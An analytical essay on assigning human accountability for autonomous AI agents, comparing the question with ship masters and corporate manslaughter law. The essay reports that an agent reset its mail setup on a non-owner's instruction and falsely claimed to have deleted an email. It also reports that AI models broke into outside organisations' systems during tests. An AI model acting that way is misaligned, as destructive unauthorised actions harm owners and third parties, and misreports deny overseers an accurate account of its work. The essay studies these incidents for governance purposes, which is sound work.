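# Assigning a single accountable human for the actions of autonomous AI agents

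## What it means to answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as a mail program or a command line, with little or no step-by-step human approval. Usually, a developer builds the model or the agent, a deployer puts it to work, and a user gives it a task. These can be three firms in three countries. When an agent causes harm, each can point to something another did, and the law does not always settle who is liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers.

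One proposed remedy is a rule that names a person in advance to answer for a defined activity, so that nobody has to look for one after an accident. Shipping has long worked this way, with a master in command of each ship and, more recently, other named roles on shore. Whether this could work for AI agents depends on what the named person would have to answer for.

### The mail-server case

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty AI researchers tried over two weeks to break six AI agents, each with email accounts, storage and a virtual machine. Each agent had an owner, the person who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. A researcher named Chris owned an agent called Ash.

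Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password, and Ash agreed. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered some partial fixes, but Natalie kept pushing. Eventually Ash said it could reset the entire mail setup on its machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation, Natalie confirmed, and Ash ran the reset. Chris didn't know about any of this until afterwards.

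Shapira and colleagues describe the loss as the owner's entire mail server, which overstates it a little. The reset wiped the mail software on Ash's machine and cut Ash off from its account. The messages were stored with an outside provider, Proton, and Chris found the email still in the mailbox there, so Ash had reported a deletion that did not happen. The reset did destroy an installation that had taken people a good deal of time to get working, and Chris reinstalled it by hand.

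Many people contributed to this small accident. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, the model Ash ran on, and released it for anyone to download. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source framework, wrote the software that connected the model to its tools. The research team gave its agents unrestricted command-line access and no limits on tool use. Natalie gave the instruction, and the loss fell on Chris, who had given none.

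Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for who is at fault: Natalie, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers and the model's provider. They do not choose among them. Even the source of the unrestricted access is unclear. Their discussion attributes it to the framework's developers, while their account of the setup presents it as one of the team's own choices. Both may be right, since a framework can offer a permission that a deployer then leaves open. The team was examining one incident on machines it controlled, with full logs. An outsider investigating a commercial agent would usually have much less information.

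### Four duties

The question "who is at fault?" confuses four kinds of responsibility that can fall on different people. **Accountability** is the duty to explain what happened to someone who can impose consequences. **Operational responsibility** is the duty to run an activity safely while it is going on. **Civil liability** is the legal duty to compensate for harm. **Criminal liability** is exposure to punishment, and for serious offences it usually depends on what the accused knew or intended.

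Nobody in the study had reason to sue or prosecute, because the team had invited people to attack the agents. But suppose Ash had handled customers' mail for a small business, an outside deployer had given it the same open permissions, and Natalie had been a stranger.

The employee in Chris's position would have had operational responsibility, because they could have restricted whose orders Ash carried out. The director of the business would have had to explain the interruption to customers, and perhaps to a regulator, despite never having worked with the agent. The business might well have sought to recover its costs from the deployer, arguing that nobody should sell an agent that takes destructive orders from strangers. A prosecutor would have looked first at the stranger, who approved the reset of someone else's machine. These four duties fall on four different parties, and they do not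 yet include any duty of the model's developer.

The separation matters for any rule that names a human. The employee could have prevented the accident but probably could not pay for a large one. The deployer could pay or buy insurance, but may not have known what Ash was doing that afternoon. Punishing the director might make other directors more careful, but it would not compensate a customer who had lost money. A proposal to make "one person accountable" must therefore specify which of these duties the person takes on.

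### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, because blaming whoever is at the top ignores the discretion of people lower down, and blaming the whole organisation obscures what each person did. AI agents make these questions harder to answer. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) uses the term "distributed causation" for cases in which no single actor controlled every link in the causal chain, and the chain can be very long. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein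 Center, interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), describes one person's task spreading across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the decisions.

The "responsibility gap" is a different difficulty, and it would arise even if one person had built, deployed and instructed the agent. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know how the machine will behave and can control it. But when a machine learns from its own experience, its maker did not write the rules it ends up following, and its operator cannot predict them. Matthias concluded that blaming either one would be unjust, that blaming the machine would be pointless, and that society must therefore give up such machines or accept that for some harms nobody is responsible. Ash fits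 this description fairly closely, since it could edit its own memory and operating instructions, and nobody had written a rule telling it to wipe a mail setup to protect a password.

Medsker and Virmani give a reason to resist the conclusion. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas moral philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for a being that can give itself moral law. When the two meanings are confused, "the system acted autonomously" begins to sound like a full explanation, even though it leaves out the people who set the permissions and authorised the deployment. This reply seems right for the mail-server case. Nobody could have predicted the particular path from a secret to a reset, but anyone could have predicted that an agent with unrestricted access would eventually break something if it took requests from everyone. That still leaves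 a gap for kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Holding a named person accountable for those harms could create a "moral crumple zone", in which someone takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His opinion is relevant to criminal liability, but it does not settle who should pay for the damage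 or who at OpenAI was in charge of the test.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, in the earliest instances in April. Anthropic reached two of the three before publishing, and neither had noticed the access. The models were working in, or interacting with, a test environment that belonged to another firm, Irregular, and the two firms had misunderstood each other about its setup. Both firms had skipped precautions that might have prevented the incidents.

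This is the problem of many hands with only two firms involved. Anthropic approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which stops short of saying that it was. The company took on the work of fixing the problems and gave a public account of events, but maintained that many factors had contributed. It did not concede that it owed anyone compensation, and it did not identify in its account any individual who was in charge of the tests.

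By 22 July, the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, was studying the OpenAI incident (Koopman, 2026, *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack*). In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*).

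Three days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister (Narayan, 2026) acknowledged that the AI Security Institute had had an incident of its own, so a public body charged with studying the risk was also among the operators. All the reported incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, which limits what they can show about agents in ordinary commercial use. Narayan also said that the agents alone had determined how to go about their tasks, and that established security measures together with thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Both claims bear directly on the responsibility gap. If both are true, the conduct was unforeseen but somebody could still have stopped it, which is an argument for operational responsibility regardless of who, if anyone, is to blame.

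The European Commission has gone further, because it can compel answers and impose fines. In August it used its enforcement powers under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had demanded information from leading developers on security and other matters, without naming the companies. By mid-October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. The Commission's AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The definition of accountability has practical consequences here, because an authority that can fine a company can demand information the company chose to leave out of its own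 published account.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It is unclear whether the proceedings would succeed, because the AI Act exempts research activities and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests. Any fine would fall on a company, which could pay it without anyone establishing which human should have been watching the agent.

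### Why shipping

Besides shipping, medieval English law on animals offers a model. Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain start from that law, as Farrar explains, and sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A risky system with an accountable owner is a "pit bull", which calls for closer regulation, and a risky system without one is a "wolf". This seems useful for deciding how strictly to regulate, but it helps less once several parties share control, as in the case of Ash, whose owner was the victim.

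Ships raise the shared-control problem directly. A ship can drown its crew or pollute a coastline, and a single firm rarely runs one alone. One company may own the ship, another manage it, a third supply the crew and a fourth hire it for a voyage. The ship flies one country's flag and calls at ports in many others, each with its own courts. Lawmakers could not wait until after each accident to work out who was in charge, so they decided in advance who commands, who monitors, who must hold a certificate and who pays, often assigning these jobs to different parties. Shipping has a long record of how these arrangements have worked, including their failures, and AI governance has nothing comparable.

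Two limits of the comparison matter throughout. A ship is one physical object, so inspectors can board it in port and refuse to let it sail, and an entry in a register refers to one hull. An agent combines a model, instructions, permissions and accounts, which different companies may hold. Ash ran on a rented virtual machine, with its mail at Proton and its conversations on the chat service Discord, so an official who wanted to detain it would first have to decide what to seize.

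Unlike ships, AI agents can be copied. Four of the six agents in the study ran on the same model, and anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 can start as many more as they can afford to run. Each copy can have a different owner and different permissions, so approving the model would reveal little about whether a particular agent is safe or who is supposed to be in charge of it. Agents also need some means of identification to tell them apart, whereas a ship can more or less be identified by its hull.

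## The ship's master, and how the job was spread ashore

For centuries, neither owners nor governments could reach a ship at sea, so the law gave the master, who commands the ship, several jobs that different people would have held on land. According to a treatise quoted in *All Hands off Deck?* (Carey, 2017), countries commonly define the master as a natural person who is responsible for the vessel and all the people and things in it, and who must enforce the maritime laws of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

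### Command, agency and public duty

Command is the most familiar part of the job. The master directs the crew, decides how the ship moves, and keeps command even when a local pilot guides it into port.

The master is also the owner's agent, meaning someone who can make contracts that bind the owner. When a ship needed repairs in a distant port, nobody could ask the owner, so the master could commit the owner's money. The Salvage Convention of 1989 still allows a master to sign a salvage contract on the owner's behalf. As the owner's agent, the master also inspects the cargo, records any defects on the bill of lading (the receipt that later buyers rely on), and can refuse to load anything dangerous. Carey suspects that an agent on shore would give in more easily to pressure to overlook a problem, since only the master has to sail with the cargo.

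The master owes other duties to the state or to strangers. A master must help people in distress at sea, unless this would seriously endanger the ship or those on board. This duty is personal, and under the Salvage Conventions the owner is not liable if the master neglects it. By contrast, when a ship breaks the collision regulations, the owner, the master and anyone else responsible for the ship's conduct at the time each commit an offence under UK law, punishable by up to two years in prison.

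These duties can put a master in a difficult position. In 2001 the master of the Norwegian cargo ship Tampa rescued over 400 people from a sinking fishing vessel at the request of the Australian authorities. According to Carey, the same authorities then threatened to prosecute him for people smuggling if he brought them into Australian waters. He eventually brought them in because some were getting sicker, and Australia did not prosecute him.

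Two international rules now support the master's position. Article 94(4) of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires flag states to put every ship under a master and officers with suitable qualifications, in areas such as seamanship and navigation. The state must also ensure that they know and observe the international rules on safety, collisions and pollution. However, the article does not stop the owner from telling the master what to do.

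The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation* sets out Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Under the regulation, the owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship and "any other person" must not "prevent or restrict" a decision that the master, using professional judgement, considers necessary for safety of life and protection of the marine environment. The owner can still insist on a port or cargo that the master dislikes for other reasons, such as expense. The UK's *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* had a similar rule, but it covered only decisions necessary for safe navigation.

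### How the work moved ashore

The master's wide authority made sense while nobody on land could reach the ship. Radio let owners send instructions to a ship at sea, and satellite telephones later let them discuss a decision while the master was still making it. Carey doubts that masters should keep the same power to bind the owner now that messages and payments are instant.

Better communication alone would mostly have moved decisions from the master to the owner, but many owners also stopped running their ships themselves. An owner can hire a ship out to a charterer, who pays for its use and decides where it trades. The owner can also hand the daily running to a technical manager, which arranges repairs, supplies and certificates and may find the ship's officers and crew through a crewing agency. The manager can also agree to take over all the owner's duties under the ISM Code, the international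 rules on safety management. Those duties include designating a person ashore to monitor the ship.

Contracts differ, but on a managed ship under charter the parties usually divide the decisions roughly like this:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What the master still does |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The charterer names the ports; the manager may review the passage plan | Plans the passage and departs from the plan when safety requires it |
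| Speed | The charterer, within limits set in the charter | Slows down for weather or traffic |
| Maintenance | The technical manager, within the owner's budget; a classification society surveys the hull | Oversees routine upkeep and reports defects |
| Crewing | The manager, subject to the flag state's minimum; a crewing agency recruits | Assigns duties and keeps discipline |
| Cargo | The charterer | Checks its condition and can refuse dangerous goods |

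The right-hand column consists largely of safety decisions, the ones SOLAS protects, but in practice the protection can be weak. Nick Chubb, a former seafarer who founded a maritime technology firm, describes shore stations that track whole fleets and call a ship when it strays too far from its approved course. In *The master's responsibility*, Chubb also recalls standing on the bridge of a loaded tanker at the height of Somali piracy while the captain took a call from shore. The caller wanted a route that would save two days but cross the high-risk area in the Gulf of Aden without guards. The caller said the decision was the captain's. Chubb took this to mean that the captain would lose the job at the next port if the answer was no, and the ship changed course.

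This is only one person's recollection, but it shows a real weakness in the rule. Formally, nobody prevented the captain from deciding, and an employer who quietly declines to renew a contract would be very hard to catch. Several seafarers who commented on Chubb's article were unsympathetic. One argued that no master can escape responsibility, however intense the pressure. Another, who had investigated accidents for insurers, complained of masters who phoned head office before answering any question.

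### The Prestige

In November 2002 the tanker Prestige was 26 years old and registered in the Bahamas. Mare Shipping was its registered owner, Universe Maritime managed it from Piraeus, Greece, and the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, surveyed its hull. Captain Apostolos Mangouras had loaded 76,972 tonnes of fuel oil in Russia and Latvia, with orders to head for Gibraltar and learn the final destination there. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004) describes such orders as common, because traders often sell a cargo while it is at sea.

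The Authority's investigators worked for the flag state, which had a reputation to consider. But their account is detailed, and Bahamian law required the ship's officers to answer them fully and truthfully. The Authority published the report on the understanding that no court would use it as evidence, since otherwise people would have been compelled to testify against themselves. It deliberately kept the officers' duty to explain what happened separate from punishment.

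At about 15:10 on 13 November, off Cape Finisterre in north-west Spain, a large wave hit the ship and the crew heard a loud bang. Within ten minutes the ship was leaning about 20 degrees to starboard. Mangouras had a distress call sent, then flooded two empty tanks on the port side, which gradually reduced the lean. At 16:50 he telephoned Universe Maritime, whose operations manager began looking for salvors. Helicopters evacuated 24 of the 27 people on board. Mangouras, the chief officer and the chief engineer stayed.

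At 18:15 the Spanish traffic centre told Mangouras that he had to accept a towline from the tug Ria de Vigo, because the ship was drifting towards the coast. He answered that his owners would arrange towage and that he needed to contact them. The centre's operator agreed that he should. Universe Maritime accepted a salvage offer by telephone just after 19:41. Its manager couldn't reach Mangouras, who was out on deck, until after 20:32. At 21:01 Mangouras told the traffic centre he was ready.

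This delay of nearly three hours became the basis of a criminal charge, though it is hard to say how much difference the delay made. The tug's crew began trying to connect a line at about 21:30, and seven attempts failed in heavy seas before 06:00. The investigators thought that emergency towing gear at the stern might have made the job easier if the crew had deployed it before most of them left. Mangouras judged the area too dangerous, and the investigators respected his decision.

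Spanish officials made most of the important decisions the next day. A surveyor from the harbour master's office came aboard and ordered Mangouras to start the main engine. Mangouras feared that the vibration would damage the hull further, but complied. The rescue centre on shore directed the tugs, which pulled the ship north-west, away from the coast and towards worse weather. Mangouras asked for a place of refuge, sheltered water where the crew could transfer the oil, and the surveyor refused. He asked twice for a more westerly course, without success. The authorities later insisted that nobody had relieved him of command, although he had no influence over where his ship went.

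Before the salvors could fly out, the harbour master required their leader to sign an undertaking to take the ship 120 miles from Spain. They boarded in the early hours of 15 November, as plating was breaking off the starboard side, and again asked for refuge without success. On 19 November the ship broke in two and sank about 130 miles offshore. The IOPC Funds, the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, put the spill, which affected Spain, France and Portugal, at about 63,200 tonnes (IOPC Funds, 2016).

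### Acquittal and conviction

Spain arrested Mangouras on 15 November, four days before the ship sank. He spent 83 days in custody before the ship's insurer put up bail of €3 million, an amount the European Court of Human Rights later upheld. In 2005, a Spanish court let him live in Greece if he reported regularly to the authorities there, according to the IOPC Funds.

The trial court in A Coruña ruled on 13 November 2013, eleven years after the accident. The defendants included Mangouras, his chief engineer and José Luis López-Sors, the former head of Spain's merchant marine, who had sent the ship out to sea. The court acquitted all of them of environmental crimes. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the court could not establish why the hull had failed. The ship held every certificate it needed, and the prosecution had not shown that the accused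 knew of the structural defects. The American Bureau of Shipping was responsible for checking the structure and apparently had not inspected the ship properly.

Most of the experts thought a port of refuge would have been the best solution, but the court found that refuge was not viable given what officials knew at the time, and that López-Sors had acted prudently. It convicted Mangouras only of disobedience, for not accepting the tow immediately. DW's *Tanker crew acquitted* (2013) reported a nine-month suspended sentence. The criminal court awarded no compensation because the disobedience had not caused the spill.

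In January 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted Mangouras of an environmental crime committed through gross negligence. He received a two-year sentence, suspended because it was his first conviction, according to Fox News' *Court gives oil disaster captain 2 year suspended sentence*. The court faulted his decision to sail at all. The Maritime Executive's *Prestige Captain Convicted of Recklessness* (2016) reports that it held he knew the ship was structurally weak and overloaded by at least 2,000 tons. Steamship Mutual, a marine insurer, says the judges also criticised his reluctance to follow the authorities' orders. The court made him liable for compensation, jointly with the owner, the ship's insurer and the international fund.

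Lawyers disagree about whether the Supreme Court could do this without hearing the evidence again. Maritime Professional's *Captain Mangouras Scapegoated Again* (2016) calls the judgment an "unorthodox revision" of the trial court's findings, whereas a commentary published by ANAVE (2016), the Spanish shipowners' association, describes the conviction as based on facts that the trial court had found proven. The main difficulty is what Mangouras knew about the hull. The trial court had found no proof that he knew of the defects that sank the ship, so a finding that he sailed with full knowledge of a weakened structure seems to change the facts as well as their legal label. Mangouras asked the Supreme Court to set its judgment aside, arguing that it breached his right to a defence. Maritime Cyprus reports that the court refused and that he appealed to the Constitutional Court.

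### Whether one person should answer

Mangouras was the only person either court convicted (Pena González, *Análisis del caso Prestige como paradigma de impunidad*). Dave Heindel of the International Transport Workers' Federation called the conviction an attempt to "deflect blame onto the shoulders of an octogenarian man" (Splash247, *Prestige ruling 'an utter travesty of justice'*). InterManager, which represents ship managers, called it "totally unfair" (Haun, 2016, *InterManager Condemns Mangouras Prison Sentence*). Both organisations have members to defend, but InterManager's protest is perhaps more interesting because managers might be expected to like a system that blames masters.

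The complaint seems largely right about what happened after the wave. Other people chose the salvors, the course and the distance from land, and ordered the engine started. The complaint is weaker on the decision to sail, which was the master's. Mangouras could check for overloading by reading the marks on the hull, even if the excess of 2,000 tons was less than 3% of the cargo. He was much less able to judge the steel. The Bahamas Maritime Authority calculated that the forces on the hull when it left Latvia were at most 62% of the permitted maximum. A master who saw those figures and a valid certificate would have had to overrule specialists to stay in port.

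The main reasons for having one commander are speed and clarity. In 1860 an English judge, Stephen Lushington, warned in a case about a pilot that "a double authority on board" would cause confusion and accidents. The Prestige accident supports this, because on the first evening a traffic centre, a manager in Greece and a salvage company were all involved in deciding whether three men on a listing deck should take a rope. The Authority's recommendations after the accident covered the need for clear lines of authority in an emergency and the authority of the master. Carey adds that the standard of care expected of a master is likely to slip if no single person remains answerable for mistakes.

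These are good reasons to give one person operational responsibility and the power to act on it, but not to prosecute only that person. They also have almost no bearing on who should pay, since no captain could cover the cost of a major oil spill. A company could easily repeat the mistake by naming an employee to answer for an AI agent when a developer chose the model, a sales team promised customers it would run all night, and the employee could be fired for switching it off.

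Chubb argues that people ashore who take over a master's decisions must also share responsibility for them. The maritime lawyer Edgar Gold, whom Carey cites, went further in 2004 and argued for abandoning the "legal fiction" that makes the master responsible for almost everything when people ashore make the operational decisions. But Gold did not expect this to happen, because it would upset a "delicate balance" between the operation of ships, liability and hull insurance, and the risks to cargo.

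## Whose fault counts as the company's

After the Prestige sank, Spanish courts could ask what Captain Mangouras himself had known. That is harder to ask of a company, which knows and intends things only through people. Often courts don't need to ask. When an employee carelessly injures someone at work, for example, the employer usually has to pay under vicarious liability, whatever the company itself thought. But when a law depends on the company's *own* fault, courts need a rule for whose state of mind counts. Counting any employee's would put the company at fault whenever one of its employees was, while counting only the board's would make the company safest when the board is told nothing.

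*Company Officers and Attribution of Knowledge* (1994) explains that English law has two ways of attributing a person's knowledge to a company. Under the general law of agency, a company can acquire knowledge from the people who act for it. Under the "directing mind and will" approach, which comes from a case about a ship with defective boilers, the law treats the people who manage and control the company as the company itself, so their knowledge is the company's knowledge.

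### The Edward Dawson

In 1915 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, decided *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum*, a case about the loss of the Edward Dawson, a tank steamer built in 1890. By the summer of 1911 the ship's charterers had complained in writing about its engines and boilers, and the owners had ordered new boilers for November, but the ship kept trading in the meantime. While it was carrying 2,011 tons of benzine from Novorossiysk to Rotterdam, salt from leaking boilers put two of its six furnaces out of use. It had too little steam to hold its position in a gale off the Dutch coast and ran aground. Benzine reached the furnaces, and the fire destroyed the ship and the cargo.

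The cargo's owners sued. Under the Merchant Shipping Act 1894, the owner of a British ship did not have to pay for cargo lost in a fire that happened "without his actual fault or privity". Privity roughly means knowing about a problem and going along with it. Parliament seems to have had a human owner in mind, but one limited company owned the Edward Dawson and another managed it. J. M. Lennard was a director of both, and the ship's register named him as the person entrusted with its management. The shipowners argued that Lennard was only their agent, so his fault was not theirs.

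Viscount Haldane rejected the argument. He reasoned that a corporation has no mind or body of its own, so a court must identify who is really its "directing mind and will". This could be the board, or a person with authority equal to the board's. Haldane did not quite find that Lennard was such a person, because he had almost no evidence about Lennard's position. Lennard never testified, and the owners did not produce the company's constitution. But the Act put the burden on the owners to prove that they were not at fault, so they lost for lack of evidence and owed £13,500.

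The effect of the directing-mind test depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The test is fairly demanding for a company that has to clear itself, since someone senior must come to court and explain what they did. But it protects the company when a prosecutor has to prove guilt, because the prosecutor must first find the right person and then prove that person guilty.

### Failing to supervise

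The "actual fault or privity" test also decided whether an owner could cap its liability after a collision or similar accident. (International rules have since made the cap much harder for claimants to break.) In two later cases, courts went as far as finding fault in senior people who had simply left things to the master.

The Lady Gwendolen carried stout from Dublin to Liverpool for Guinness. In November 1961, travelling at full speed in thick fog, it hit and sank an anchored ship in the Mersey. The master habitually relied on radar to go fast in fog, and anyone who checked the ship's records would have seen this. In 1965 the Court of Appeal refused to let Guinness cap its liability, because the assistant managing director responsible for the ships had never made sure that anyone supervised how the masters used radar. Guinness was mainly a brewer, but the court held it to the standard of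 a reasonable shipowner.

In *The Marion* (House of Lords, 1984), a tanker's anchor fouled an oil pipeline off north-east England. The master was using an out-of-date chart that did not show the pipeline. The owners wanted to limit their liability to less than £1 million, against claims of about $25 million. They had hired a management company in London, and its managing director's faults counted as theirs. He had left the charts to the master, with no proper system for checking that they were up to date. He had also failed to ensure that his staff would tell him about important matters while he was away, so he never saw an inspector's report that the charts needed correcting.

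The managing director did not know about the bad chart, and the court faulted him for arranging things so that he would not find out. This approach seems right for AI agents as well as ships. An executive who tells staff to deploy AI agents and never asks which permissions they have is in much the same position. But in both shipping cases, an identifiable senior person had the job of overseeing ships, and the owners had to prove they were not at fault.

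### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Vehicles board a roll-on roll-off ferry through large doors at the bow or stern and park on open decks that run the length of the ship. Water on such a deck can rush from side to side, so a fairly small amount can capsize the ship. The Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover at 18:05 on 6 March 1987, with 459 passengers and 80 crew on board, according to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. Its bow doors were open, and water poured in as it gathered speed. It capsized about four minutes after passing the outer breakwater.

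The official death toll from the capsize of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is 193. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* notes that the 1987 inquiry report gave 188 confirmed deaths and that some accounts still use that figure.

The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin and missed the call to stations. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but took this to mean making sure the assistant bosun was at the controls. He could have waited to watch the doors close, which would have taken less than three minutes. But loading officers felt under pressure to leave the berth immediately, and the company's instructions also required him on the bridge.

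The master, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light for them. The company's standing orders told heads of department to report anything that would make the ship unready for sea. If no report came by sailing time, the master was to assume that the ship was ready. Lewry heard nothing and sailed. He would have heard nothing whether an officer had checked the doors or a seaman had slept through the call.

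The company had been warned. In 1983 the assistant bosun of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had also fallen asleep, and the ship had left Dover with its bow and stern doors open. In June 1985 the Pride's master, Captain Blowers, wrote to the managers ashore to suggest a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed. One manager wrote on the memo, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Another asked whether the bridge needed an indicator to show that the deck storekeeper was "awake and sober". Masters raised the idea again in 1986, without success. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted lights to its other ships. Several masters had also complained in writing, with little effect, that ships were sailing with more passengers than the law allowed.

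Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, called the chief officer's failure the most immediate cause of the disaster. He also held Lewry responsible for the loss of the ship, even though Lewry had followed a system approved by the ship's senior master. Sheen suspended Lewry's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two. He could not impose the same penalty on the directors because they did not need certificates.

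But Sheen placed the underlying faults "higher up in the Company". The directors had not asked themselves what orders they should give for the safety of their ships, and everyone in management, down to the junior superintendents, shared the blame. The company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He also criticised the view of someone in management that it was better to let roles evolve than to define them. The disaster became a major reason for the ISM Code.

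### Why the prosecution collapsed

An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals, from the assistant bosun up to directors, with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. The trial judge, Turner, ruled that a company could too, but he then had to decide how a prosecutor could prove that a company had done so.

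By then English courts had extended Haldane's idea to criminal law, where lawyers call it the identification doctrine. In *Tesco v Nattrass* in 1971, the House of Lords let a supermarket chain blame a branch manager for an offence because he was not part of the company's mind. Lord Reid would have included the board, the managing director and "perhaps other superior officers". Viscount Dilhorne's narrower test covered only people in actual control who took orders from nobody else in the company.

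In October 1990 Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, gives the fullest account of the ruling in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996). To convict the company, the jury would have had to convict someone who embodied it, and there wasn't enough evidence against any such person. Turner also held that English law did not allow "aggregation", or adding up the faults of several people. Aggregation would have let the jury consider a careless director, a dismissive manager and a badly written order together, even if no single failing was serious enough for manslaughter.

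The case against the individuals failed for a different reason. The law then required that each had ignored, or knowingly run, an "obvious and serious" risk that the ship would sail with its doors open. Current and former P&O masters testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described extra precautions on their own ships but did not call P&O's system obviously dangerous. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the 1983 incident, although someone could suggest an indicator light without expecting a disaster. The Commission thought such evidence would have caused difficulty for the prosecution even with aggregation. The identification doctrine is therefore only part of the reason the prosecution failed, though it has received most of the attention.

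Requiring a directing mind to be at fault creates a perverse incentive. Nobody at the company had overall responsibility for safety, and the Commission observed that in such a case it is almost impossible to find a directing mind whose failings count. The Herald Families Association, which represented the bereaved, said a board could build an "impenetrable defence" by never giving any of its members the job. A company that names a safety director becomes easier to convict than one that leaves the position vague. Under such a doctrine, a voluntary scheme for naming a person responsible for a company's AI agents would put careful companies at a legal disadvantage.

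Small companies had no such protection. The first English manslaughter conviction of a company came in 1994, against OLL Ltd, a one-man business whose managing director was plainly its directing mind. Prosecutors tried again with a large company, Great Western Trains, after a rail crash at Southall in 1997. The court again refused to aggregate what different people knew, and the judge said any change was up to Parliament, as Personnel Today reported. The company pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine.

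### A crime of bad management

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* removed the need to identify a guilty individual. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected". Senior management's role must also be a substantial element in the breach.

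Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or in running it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter*, a guide for prosecutors, explains that the term covers more than directors, and that senior managers' failings need not amount to a gross breach by themselves. Prosecutors can now add up the failings of several people. They need not show that the risk of death was obvious, although evidence that it was would help them.

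The Law Commission had proposed a similar offence in 1996, without the senior-management requirement. Applying its proposal to the Herald, the Commission thought a jury could probably find that the company's failure to devise a safe system was a cause of the deaths, even if the immediate cause was a sleeping seaman. In the Commission's view, a company that organises its work as if its employees never made mistakes is at fault when one of them does.

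Prosecutors using the 2007 Act would also have to prove senior management's part, which Sheen's findings about the board would make fairly easy. Gross breach would be the hardest element to prove. P&O could again call masters who had seen nothing wrong, but the Act allows the jury to consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that encouraged or tolerated a breach of safety law. The 1983 incident and the comments on Blowers's memo would be strong evidence of those. The Act also covers deaths on UK-registered ships abroad, so the location would not be an obstacle. The case would very likely reach a jury this time, and a conviction seems more likely than not.

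The punishment is a fine, with a sentencing range of £180,000 to £20 million, and the court can also order the company to fix what went wrong. Disaster Action, another group for bereaved families, had pointed out to the Commission that shareholders, workers and customers may end up bearing a company's fine. No individual can be guilty of the corporate offence, even as an accessory, so to punish a director, prosecutors must prove that the director committed gross negligence manslaughter.

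Prosecutors have brought fewer cases under the Act than many people expected. Roper (2022) argues that the main cause is the complicated enforcement system, not the need to prove senior management's involvement, and that it is unfair to call the Act a failure.

### The senior-manager rule

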